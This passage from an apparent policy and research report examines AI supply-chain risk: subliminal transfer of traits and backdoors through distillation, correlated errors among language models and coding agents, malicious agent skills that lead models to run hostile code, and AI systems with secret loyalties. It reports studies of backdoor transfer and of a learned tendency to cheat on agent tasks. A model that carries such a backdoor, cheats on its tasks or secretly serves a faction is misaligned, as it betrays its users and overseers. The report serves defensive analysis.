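Feng and colleagues disputed the claim about rank because the earlier comparison had used one learning rate throughout, although low ranks need a higher one. Once they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and declined steadily as rank increased, instead of rising and then falling. A fully fine-tuned student trained on 25,800 sequences named the cat only 3% of the time, but one trained on 500,000 acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect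 as adding new examples.

Two other studies found similar results. Tang and colleagues found transfer in a fully fine-tuned Pythia model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) studied a model that produces both text and images, and found that the teacher's trait became more likely in the text answers of all 12 students at each rank tested. The effect weakened little between rank 8 and rank 256, and fully fine-tuned students still drew more cats than the original model did.

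The claim that the effect exists only with adapters therefore looks wrong, but the warning about fragility still seems partly justified. Feng and colleagues reported each student's results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, which is close to the worst case for a supplier. They also tested their students with the same default prompt used in training, so their results do not resolve the objection about context. A company that writes its own system prompt might see a much weaker trait than these experiments suggest.

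Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, offer a way to reconcile some of the conflicting results. They searched for the system prompt that would best explain a set of number sequences, and in 18 of 20 attempts the prompt they recovered named the teacher's favourite animal. They could sometimes recover the animal even from data that had not changed the student's preferences. When they changed how such students were trained, some acquired the teacher's preference. In those cases the data already contained the signal, and the training method determined whether it affected the student.

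### What a common teacher means for suppliers

Two suppliers who buy the same distillation data may therefore get different results. One that trains an adapter on a modest amount of the data could acquire a hidden trait, while another that retrains every weight on the same data does not. If both distil on a large scale, that difference may disappear. The risk is greatest when both start from the teacher's own base model, because the trait then transfers most strongly and both suppliers also inherit any backdoor in the base.

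Most of this evidence concerns favourite animals, and a backdoor (a security flaw that appears on a trigger) is more complicated to pass on. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that subliminal learning can pass on a backdoor and, in another case, a tendency to cheat on tasks given to an agent. They describe this as proof that such transfer exists, and warn that it depends heavily on the exact set-up. Their results are not evidence that a backdoored teacher would usually infect its students.

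A trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher model with a preference for emerald could make a student favour green more than emerald. In 75% of 900 comparisons, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own. Every student had the same base model as its teacher. Nobody has established that backdoors change in a similar way. If they do, two students of one teacher might misbehave differently, so comparing their answers would be more likely to reveal a problem, but testing for the teacher's exact behaviour would be more likely to miss it.

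Suppliers can still reduce the risk from a shared teacher. Draganov and colleagues found that the transfer they studied depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. Mixing in plenty of data from other sources should therefore weaken this kind of transfer, but not backdoors. A supplier could also run the prompt-recovery method of Hu and colleagues on a teacher's data before training. When they mixed trait-bearing data with unrelated data, the method identified the trait whenever the mixture could still change the student. The method has to use the student's own base model, so two suppliers with different base models would each have to run it.

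## How often do models from different suppliers fail together?

A buyer who compares several suppliers' models can catch a mistake only if the models don't all make it. No one seems to have published measurements of how often commercial models share a backdoor. But researchers have measured how often models share ordinary mistakes, and earlier researchers studied the same question for programs that people wrote by hand.

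### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1980s, engineers who ran several versions of a program side by side usually assumed that separately written versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote 18, all from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any books but not one another.

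Before accepting a program, Knight and Leveson ran it on 200 random cases. They used different cases for each program so that the test wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program that had been tested several million times. Each program produced 241 results per case, and one wrong result counted as a failure.

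Six of the programs never failed, 17 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases, and the other four succeeded on more than 99%. Yet on some cases eight programs failed at once. If failures were independent, the chance of eight programs failing together in any of a million cases would be below one in ten billion, even if every program had failed as often as these figures allow. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level, according to their conclusion as quoted on the blog of Jack Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*.

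When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. This may explain why their programs failed together, and it fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory, which attributes such failures to inputs that are hard for everyone.

Some supporters of multi-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

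### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in language models. They used the published answers to multiple-choice exam questions from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They left out all other questions because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

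How often two models would pick the same wrong answer by chance depends on the number of options. A HELM question has three wrong answers, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have ten options, which lowers the rate to 12.7%.

The last three rows of the table come from a regression, which estimates how much each factor adds when the others stay the same.

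| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected by chance when both are wrong | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs above the chance level | 100% | 97.5% |
| Added if the same company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have the same architecture | 7.6 points | not available |
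| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

Changing supplier helps less than a buyer might hope. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with different makers and different architectures still chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, which is about 27 percentage points above chance. Sharing both a maker and an architecture adds only about 14 points more.

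The effect of accuracy is more worrying, because buyers look for the most accurate models. On HELM, it was about six times as large as the effect of coming from the same company. Kim and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues that used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Errors in the answer key might account for part of this. If the key marks the wrong option as correct, several good models will give the right answer and appear to share a mistake. Plausible wrong options could have a similar effect, since a model that can work out most of a question may still choose the most plausible one. Shared errors from either cause would not mean that the models had a common source.

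One pair's agreement is much harder to explain this way. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and chose the same wrong answer on all but about four of them (99.87%). By comparison, two related Llama models from Meta agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the Google and Writer models. The agreement doesn't prove a connection, but a buyer considering both models would have good reason to ask about one.

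Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated models affect job applicants. Each employer ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, an applicant would have a 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, chance of getting no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the shared rejections were mistakes. But when one employer's model underrates an applicant, the next employer's model may underrate them too.

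Correlated errors also make it less useful to have one supplier's model review another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct. Each model used as a judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, often most of all those from its own developer.

Even strong agreement is a poor guide to correctness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected by asking models the same hard questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question were the same, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller exploratory check, GPT and Claude models shared confident wrong answers more often than chance would predict, at least among the two smaller sizes. GPT-4.1 is no longer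 a leading model, so the 48% probably doesn't apply to current ones, but a program counting votes still can't treat a large majority as proof.

### Measuring diversity by compression

If buyers can't tell much from a supplier's name about whether its model will fail differently from others, they need another way to choose. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried comparing the patterns in what models write. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then used a file compressor to measure how much two models' replies differed.

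A compressor saves space by reusing patterns it has already met. If two replies have many patterns in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them alone. The distance between replies x and y is

D(x, y) = [C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / larger of C(x) and C(y)

where C is the compressed size and xy is the two replies joined together. Suppose one reply compresses to 400 bytes and the other to 500. If the joined text compresses to 600 bytes, the distance is (600 − 400)/500, or 0.4. If it needs 850 bytes, little of the first reply helped with the second, and the distance is 0.9.

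A compression-based measure can rate two replies as similar just because they use the same characters in similar proportions. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every reply and measured the distances again. They kept only the part of each original distance that the shuffled distance didn't predict. This part reflects the order of the text, such as habitual phrases and ways of arranging a reply.

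They then tested whether this measure predicted shared errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. Each model answered every question five times. For each of the 703 model pairs, they calculated how far agreement on wrong answers exceeded chance. A score of zero means agreement at the chance level, and one means the greatest possible excess. They adjusted the chance level for each model's error rate and for how often other models chose a question's wrong answers.

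The average excess was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and about half that, 0.086, among the pairs with the most different writing. Sorting the pairs by how much their replies differed in meaning made almost no difference, with an excess of 0.141 in the most similar group and 0.139 in the most different one, so two models can apparently say different things and still fail together.

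The measure requires only the models' output, so a buyer could use it on closed models. But it is a weak guide to how often any particular pair will fail together. After the team allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the measure's average rank correlation with shared error was −0.216, which corresponds to less than 5% of the variation in rank. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four. The researchers also did not build voting systems from the most different pairs to test whether those systems made fewer mistakes.

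Even the most different pairs of models shared more errors than chance would predict. The correction for chance treats the models' errors as independent, so part of the excess probably comes from questions that are hard for every model. A buyer can't remove that part by choosing suppliers more carefully.

### What voting gains in code

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding-agent systems, which ran 23 models in total, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-case test. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random cases.

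Twenty-seven programs never failed. At least two programs failed on each of 429 cases, compared with about 115 cases expected if they failed independently. Most failures involved two of the 15 conditions that the programs had to check, and many programs contained the same geometric mistake. They needed the smallest circle that contains three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

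Using a different agent system helped only a little. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same cases in 65% of pairs from the same system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

The researchers also tried a majority vote with every possible trio of programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. This reduction is useful, but trios of independent programs with the same failure rates would have averaged about 0.3 failures.

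The shared mistake probably accounts for nearly all the failures that remained. The published totals fit a simple scenario in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 cases. A random trio contains at least two of those 18 programs 31.3% of the time, so at least two programs in a trio would fail together on an average of 131 cases.

The average also makes voting look more useful than it was for most programs. One program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined. Without it, a single program would fail about 173 times on average, and the same reasoning suggests a trio would still fail more than 120 times. About 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

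In this experiment, choosing a good supplier would have worked better than voting. None of the OpenAI Codex programs that passed the first test failed afterwards. But a buyer couldn't have learned this from the 200-case test, because a program that fails 419 times in a million has about a 92% chance of passing it.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered a wider range of tasks. They asked 12 models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. After discarding the 41% of programs that failed basic tests, they formed groups of three and five and took majority votes. They defined reliability as the chance of passing every test for a problem, and calculated how much voting would have improved it if the programs had failed independently.

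| Programs in the vote | Reliability | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.88 | – |
| Three, from different models | 0.90 | 44% |
| Three, from the same model | 0.92 | 27% |
| Five, from different models | 0.91 | 44% |
| Five, from the same model | 0.94 | 24% |

Voting among programs from different models achieved less than half the gain it would have if the programs had failed independently, and voting among programs from a single model achieved about a quarter. Yet the single-model groups were more reliable overall, probably because stronger models had more usable programs and so supplied more of those groups. Programs from one strong model can evidently be more reliable together than programs from a mix of models that includes weak ones.

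Changing the prompt's style made almost no difference to which tests a program failed, so asking the same model in three ways is a poor substitute for adding a second model. Changing the programming language helped slightly more.

Programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which matters because attackers often look for unusual inputs. About 72% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance on edge cases, compared with 66% on ordinary tests. The team also examined faulty programs by hand and found that programs which failed different tests often had the same underlying fault, so counting shared failures can make two programs look more independent than they are.

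Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. The scoring method may explain part of the difference. With ten tests, two programs that fail only the same one test get a similarity score of 3. If a strong program fails one test and a weak program fails that test and four others, the score is only 1, even though the weak program shares the strong one's only failure. Comparisons between strong and weak models therefore tend to give lower scores. The two studies also used different tasks, and neither settles whether today's best models are becoming more alike.

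Both coding studies counted wrong outputs, not security flaws, so the company with the coding assistant shouldn't assume that voting would reduce security flaws by the same amount.

### Malicious skills that get past three models

A test of deliberate attacks gives a more encouraging result. Coding agents can use public marketplaces to download *skills*, packages of instructions and example code for particular tasks. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) produced 1,070 malicious skills and tested them on several agents. They counted a skill as getting past a model if the model wrote or ran the malicious code.

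The table compares three models from different developers, all running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. The fourth row is the product of the three models' individual rates.

| Model | Skills that got past | Share of 1,070 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 144 | 13.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 180 | 16.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 219 | 20.5% |
| All three, if independent | about 5 | 0.46% |
| All three, as observed | 17 | 1.6% |

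The counts for single models match the paper's detailed results. The joint count is less clear, because one sentence could mean that 17 skills got past all three models in addition to a skill the paper discusses separately, which would make 18, or 1.7%. With either count, about three and a half times as many skills got past all three models as would be expected if the models failed independently.

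Even so, the joint rate is about an eighth of the rate for the best single model, which is why Qu and colleagues recommend using several models as a defence. To get the full benefit, a company would have to stop whenever any one of the three models flags a problem. A majority vote would be much weaker. If the models failed independently, about 7.5% of the skills would still get past at least two of them, more than half the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone.

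Stopping whenever any of the three models objects could also block harmless skills. Qu and colleagues tested only malicious skills, so their results don't show how often this would happen. If each model independently refused 5% of harmless skills (an invented figure), about 14% of them would be blocked.

The result also depends on the software around the models. In OpenHands, another agent system, which had no protective checks of its own, 22% to 34% of the skills got past each model. Qu and colleagues don't report how many got past all three models in OpenHands, but the number would probably be higher than in Claude Code.

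The 1.6% figure applies to an attacker who publishes skills without first testing them on all three models. A more careful attacker could test many skills and publish only those that work on all three. Using several models makes this search longer, but that may not be much of an obstacle for an attacker who can generate skills automatically.

### Why benchmarks can't rule out a shared backdoor

The studies above measured ordinary mistakes or attacks from outside the model. They can't show whether two models have the same backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

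Suppose two models learned the same backdoor and its trigger appears in one prompt out of 100,000. In a test with as many questions as HELM, the chance that any question contains the trigger is only about 13%. An attacker can make the chance practically zero by choosing a phrase that no benchmark uses. A low error correlation therefore doesn't rule out a shared backdoor.

A high error correlation doesn't show that two models share a backdoor either, since they may simply find the same questions difficult.

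Larger benchmarks would not solve the problem. To show with 95% confidence that two models fail together on fewer than one prompt in a million, a tester would need about three million prompts without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures in life-critical software, where failures have to be extremely rare. The difficulty is worse for backdoors, because the test prompts would also have to resemble the ones an attacker will use.

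A better experiment would start with triggers the researchers already know. Ghanem suggests planting harmless test material, called "poisoning canaries", in public sources to find out whether two models learned from the same data. Researchers could extend this by creating 100 backdoors, each with its own meaningless trigger and harmless reply. They would place the backdoors in copies of sources that suppliers share, such as a web archive or a teacher model's answers. Several developers who don't know the triggers would then filter the material and train models in their usual way.

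The researchers would test every finished model with all 100 triggers. Suppose 40 worked in one developer's model and 30 in another's. If the developers' filtering and training were independent, about 12 would work in both. If 28 worked in both, nearly every backdoor that reached the second model would also have reached the first, and buying from both developers would give little protection against poison in that source. The researchers would also need to test some triggers they never planted, to check that models don't give the harmless replies by chance.

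If enough developers took part, the researchers could compare this overlap with each pair's error correlation on ordinary benchmarks. That would show whether buyers can use benchmark results as even a rough sign of protection against shared poison. A university group could afford a version with small models, but testing commercial models would require suppliers to let outsiders put test material into their training data. The experiment would also not cover a supplier that adds its own backdoor after filtering.

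## Should buyers and governments require several suppliers?

No one appears to have run such an experiment, so a government that requires several suppliers has to rely on theory and indirect evidence. Some authorities already ask for a choice of suppliers, and others ask for protection against poisoning, but they rarely connect the two.

### What the US government asks for

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon and the US intelligence agencies to update their procurement within 120 days so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors" (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The order's stated aims are to give officials models as good as those the public can use, to end dependence on single vendors, and to keep AI systems available in a conflict.

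The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The public text never mentions poisoning, and this rule is the closest it comes to addressing it. The rule would cover a supplier that added a backdoor in an update, but it might not cover a backdoor already in the model on delivery, since that would require no later change. The memorandum also calls for testing and for a classified annex, which may go further.

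Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a similar reason in September. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, he called it a mistake to have relied on one model, Anthropic's, because it might have fallen behind its rivals. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused those terms and designated the company a "supply chain risk". The designation followed this dispute over permitted uses, and Vincent mentions no suspicion of a poisoned model. A federal judge ruled against the designation in August, and a second court case was still open in September.

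Trump issued the memorandum on 5 June (MeriTalk, *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*), so the deadline fell on 3 October. By then the Pentagon had added suppliers. On 31 August it put OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok alongside Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, a portal meant for more than three million people. An official told Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, that the aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock". By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic to other suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* also mentions agreements with eight AI companies, but those date from May, before the memorandum.

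None of this shows that any agency rewrote its procurement procedures by the deadline. The memorandum didn't require agencies to publish the new procedures, so they may have made the changes without announcing them.

The Pentagon did issue new guidance on buying AI, as Harper (2026) reported on 23 October in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. But the guidance implements a different order, on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It lets officials ask suppliers how they trained and evaluated a model, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The answers could help to trace a model's upstream sources, though that isn't their purpose. The guidance might even reduce the choice of suppliers, because its broad language could deter smaller contractors, as Lyskawa (2026) warns in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*.

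GenAI.mil offers three models, which protects against a supplier that fails or falls behind. It protects much less against poisoning, because a user who asks only one model has no second answer to compare with the first.

### Security standards and EU law

US security standards do give deliberate attacks as a reason for diversity. In its catalogue of security controls, NIST tells organisations to use a diverse set of sources for whichever components and services they select (control SR-3(1)). NIST's explanation, reproduced in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is that diversity can make adversaries less likely to find and target the supply chain, and can limit the damage if they succeed. NIST also mentions natural disasters and the risk that a replacement part will be unavailable.

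Buying from several suppliers limits the damage from a poisoned model or dataset when each supplier handles only part of the work. It probably does not make a successful attack less likely if an attacker needs to compromise only one supplier or can poison a source that all of them use.

The SL5 standard is a draft from a non-profit task force, written for laboratories that build the most advanced models. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues treat the data entering a laboratory as a critical asset, since an attacker could use it to poison or backdoor a model. They ask laboratories to use diverse suppliers "where feasible", particularly for critical components, and to add other safeguards where the market offers too little choice.

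They are stricter about connections between a laboratory's sites, which must pass through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier. Using different suppliers works well here because an attacker has to defeat both devices to read the traffic, and because the second device doesn't need to check whether the first encrypted it properly. Two language models that write code are much harder to combine in this way.

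For poisoned data, the draft relies on isolation and screening instead. All outside data must stay in a separate area until it passes automated checks, and people review whatever the checks flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They also require laboratories to investigate their suppliers' suppliers, down to the fourth and fifth parties in the chain. For buyers worried about shared sources, this requirement is probably more useful than the general request for diversity.

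Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to include measures against the poisoning of data and pretrained components, where appropriate. It mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but it doesn't require several suppliers. Article 25 requires component suppliers to agree in writing with the maker of a high-risk system on what information and technical access they will provide, but exempts many open-source components. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

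### Secret loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar made a more direct case for diversity in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought (April 2025). They worry about AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution but serve one person or a small group. They advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, in case one of them has built in such a loyalty. Audits give limited reassurance. Lamerton and Roger found that they often miss a narrow loyalty when the auditors don't know whom it favours.

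How much using several suppliers helps depends on how many systems a plotter needs to control. If one provider's models ran all of a country's military logistics, a secret loyalty in those models could give the plotter control of the whole system. With three providers, only one of them compromised, the plotter would control about a third, and the other two might notice and resist. But if a third is enough, for instance because it includes the capital's communications, adding providers makes a successful plot more likely. The government would then do better to require approval from two providers' models for any critical action.

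The suppliers also have to be independent of the person who wants the models' loyalty. A head of state who could pressure every domestic supplier could compromise all of their models, however many suppliers there were. Foreign suppliers might be harder for that person to control, but they bring risks from their own governments.

The Pentagon wants several suppliers, and a buyer with alternatives can more easily replace a supplier that refuses a particular use, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. This is an advantage if the refusal was unreasonable, but it removes a useful check if the supplier was refusing to help with an abuse of power.

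### From one buyer to a market

When many buyers choose the same supplier, each may be making a sensible decision while the market as a whole becomes more fragile. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop.

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. In their model, companies hire from the same pool of applicants, and each chooses between its own evaluation and a shared algorithm that is more accurate than any one company's evaluation. If they all use the algorithm, the companies can still hire worse employees overall.

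An example with invented numbers shows how. Two companies each hire one person from the same three applicants, two of whom are suitable. The companies choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining applicant on its list. Each company's own staff rank the unsuitable applicant first 15% of the time, second 45% and last 40%. The algorithm ranks that applicant second 50% of the time and last 50%.

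| Who uses the algorithm | Company A hires the unsuitable applicant | Company B does | One of them does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.4% | 23.4% | 46.9% |
| Only A | 10.6% | 26.3% | 36.9% |
| Both | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

Company A gains by adopting the algorithm, and Company B then gains a little by doing the same, but both end up worse off than if neither had used it. When they share a ranking, the company that chooses second has to take the applicant ranked second, who is the unsuitable one half the time. With separate rankings, that company would have based its choice on a fresh assessment of the applicants.

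The result depends on how accurate the algorithm is. If it ranked the unsuitable applicant last 60% of the time instead of 50%, each company's risk would fall to 20% and both would be better off sharing the algorithm. The loss also occurs only if the companies compete for the same people. If each hired from its own pool, a more accurate algorithm would help both. In April 2026, Hedden and Raghavan went further and argued that the common objections to monoculture either fail or are not decisive.

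Most of this debate has little bearing on poisoning. Neither the hiring result nor complaints that one algorithm may turn the same person away everywhere involve an attacker. But the hiring result shows that buyers who each choose well can still produce a bad outcome together, and the same can happen with a poisoned supplier.

Suppose 100 banks each need a model, and every supplier has a 2% chance of being compromised. If all the banks use one supplier, there is a 2% chance that all 100 are affected, so the average number affected is two. If ten unconnected suppliers each serve ten banks, the average is still two, and the chance that at least one bank is affected rises to 18%. But the chance that at least half the banks are affected at once falls below one in a million.

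Each bank faces the same 2% risk in both cases, so none has much reason to pay extra for a less popular supplier. But the difference may matter a great deal to the country, which can cope with ten damaged banks far better than with 100. This is the best argument for a government to intervene rather than leave the choice to buyers. A monoculture's good average performance doesn't weaken the argument, because a backdoored model can perform well until someone uses the trigger.

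However, the 2% may change as a market becomes more concentrated. A supplier that serves every bank is a more attractive target, but it can also afford better security than ten small ones. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI suppliers. If the ten suppliers all build on one base model, the banks are nearly as exposed to a single poisoned model as they would be with one supplier.

### A simulated attack on the banks

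*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates how an attack on one AI vendor might affect a banking system. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells financial-crime detection software to banks. The simulation has 60 invented vendors and 220 invented banks. The average bank uses about 11 vendors, and the largest vendor serves 194 of the 220 banks.

The simulation starts with one infected vendor and runs in steps. At each step, an infected vendor has a 10% chance of infecting any other vendor that serves one of the same banks. It may also disrupt the banks it serves, especially those that rely heavily on AI. Badly disrupted banks cause losses at the banks that lent to them, and a bank defaults when its losses exceed a set share of its capital. Infected vendors gradually recover as they repair their systems.

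The table gives average results. "Ten minor vendors" means that the attacker compromises ten randomly chosen vendors of low importance at once.

| Vendors compromised at the start | Banks disrupted at the peak | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One of the most important | 128 | $1,612 billion |
| Two of the most important | 187 | $3,021 billion |
| One of middling importance | 71 | $194 billion |
| One minor vendor | 12 | none |
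| Ten minor vendors | about 27 | almost none |

An attack on one of the most important vendors also caused about eight banks to default. Leytes concludes that the danger comes from the concentration of vendors, not their number. Attacks on ten minor vendors disrupted about a fifth as many banks as an attack on one major vendor, although Leytes calls the difference an order of magnitude.

This is weak evidence that a less concentrated market would be safer. The ten vendors were classed as minor because banks relied on them less, so the attack had less to disrupt. A fairer test would keep the banks' total reliance on AI the same and spread it over more vendors of similar size.

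The assumption about infection matters even more. An average vendor shares a bank with about 41 others, so in the early stages it would infect roughly 23 of them before it recovered. Stolen passwords might spread this way, but a backdoor in one vendor's model doesn't get into another's just because they share a customer. The assumption also makes diversity look worse than it should for backdoors, because under it a bank that hires an extra vendor creates new routes for infection. None of the paper's six main scenarios changes the number of vendors per bank.

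Leytes also treats an outage, a backdoor and a theft of data as the same event once they reach a bank, and warns that no number in the paper is a forecast for a real institution. The finding that slower repairs increase the damage probably applies to real outages. When repairs took twice as long, an attack on a top vendor disrupted 152 banks instead of 128 and caused about 45% more damage. A bank with a tested replacement could recover sooner, but repairs for a backdoor can't start until someone notices it.

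### What extra suppliers cost

Changing suppliers can take months. About six months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk, it still had to move a tenth of its classified work. Michael said the change was going very well and that users preferred the new models, but he was defending his own department's decision. A smaller company would have less work to move but might not finish sooner, because it would also have fewer people to do it.

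Keeping a second supplier ready from the start avoids much of that delay, but someone has to keep its tools, instructions and tests up to date. Having more models also doesn't guarantee better work. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer achieved as much as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil didn't let users build agents or connect a model to their email. This is one person's estimate, and it compares whole systems, not just models, but it suggests that a government could meet a requirement for multiple vendors and still leave its staff with poor tools.

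The buyer may also have to accept a weaker model. In experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, three programs from the same model were more reliable on average than three from different models. Each added supplier that sees secrets could leak them, and the buyer has to divide its attention among more contracts, updates and audits.

### One well-audited supplier or three lightly audited ones

Suppose the company with the coding assistant can pay for one thorough audit, which catches 80% of compromised suppliers, or for three lighter audits that each catch 40%. These audit figures are invented. As before, every supplier has a 2% chance of being compromised before auditing. After auditing, the chance of an undetected compromise is 0.4% for the single supplier and 1.2% for each of the three. In the table, we assume that the light audits, which use the same methods, either all catch a shared compromise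 or all miss it.

| Harm | One supplier, thorough audit | Three, β = 0 | Three, β = 0.1 | Three, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supplier leaks secrets that all can see | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| A wrong answer wins a majority vote | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.15% | 0.61% |

For protecting secrets, the single supplier is much safer at any value of the shared fraction, β. When the company decides by vote, three suppliers are safer as long as β is below about a third. Above that, the company would do better to spend the money on the thorough audit.

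The choice also depends on how much more a thorough audit catches than a light one. It might catch most of the crude backdoors that a light one misses. A capable malicious supplier might pass both. If neither audit caught anything, the single supplier's risk would return to 2%, and a vote among three would be safer at every value of β in the table. But an attacker that capable would probably target a source the suppliers share, so the company would also need a check that doesn't depend on any of these models, such as a person who reviews sensitive changes.

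For this company, one carefully chosen model with little access to secrets is probably a better starting point than three models with access to everything. Votes on code are difficult to arrange, so a second model would be more useful as a reviewer. Using several suppliers could give good protection to a bank that uses models to approve or block payments, if the suppliers really are separate. The models' answers are easy to compare, and the bank can let any one model stop a suspicious payment.

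Governments can ease part of the trade-off by paying for audits that every buyer can use. If 100 buyers each examine three suppliers, they pay for 300 audits, most of them shallow. A public body could examine the same three suppliers thoroughly, once per version. The US has the beginnings of such an arrangement. MeriTalk reports that an executive order of 2 June asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners. It is unclear whether the testers will look for backdoors. If every buyer relied on a single public auditor, it could also miss the same problem in every supplier's models and leave all the buyers exposed.

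A rule that only required two suppliers would be a poor defence against poisoning, because a buyer could satisfy it with two products built on the same model, such as Kimi K2.5. A government that wanted protection would have to specify which decisions need a second model, and require that model to have a different base and be able to stop an action. It would also need suppliers to disclose their upstream sources so that it could check compliance. A rule to protect against loss of service could be much simpler. It would require the buyer to have a replacement on a different host and to switch to it occasionally to make sure it works.
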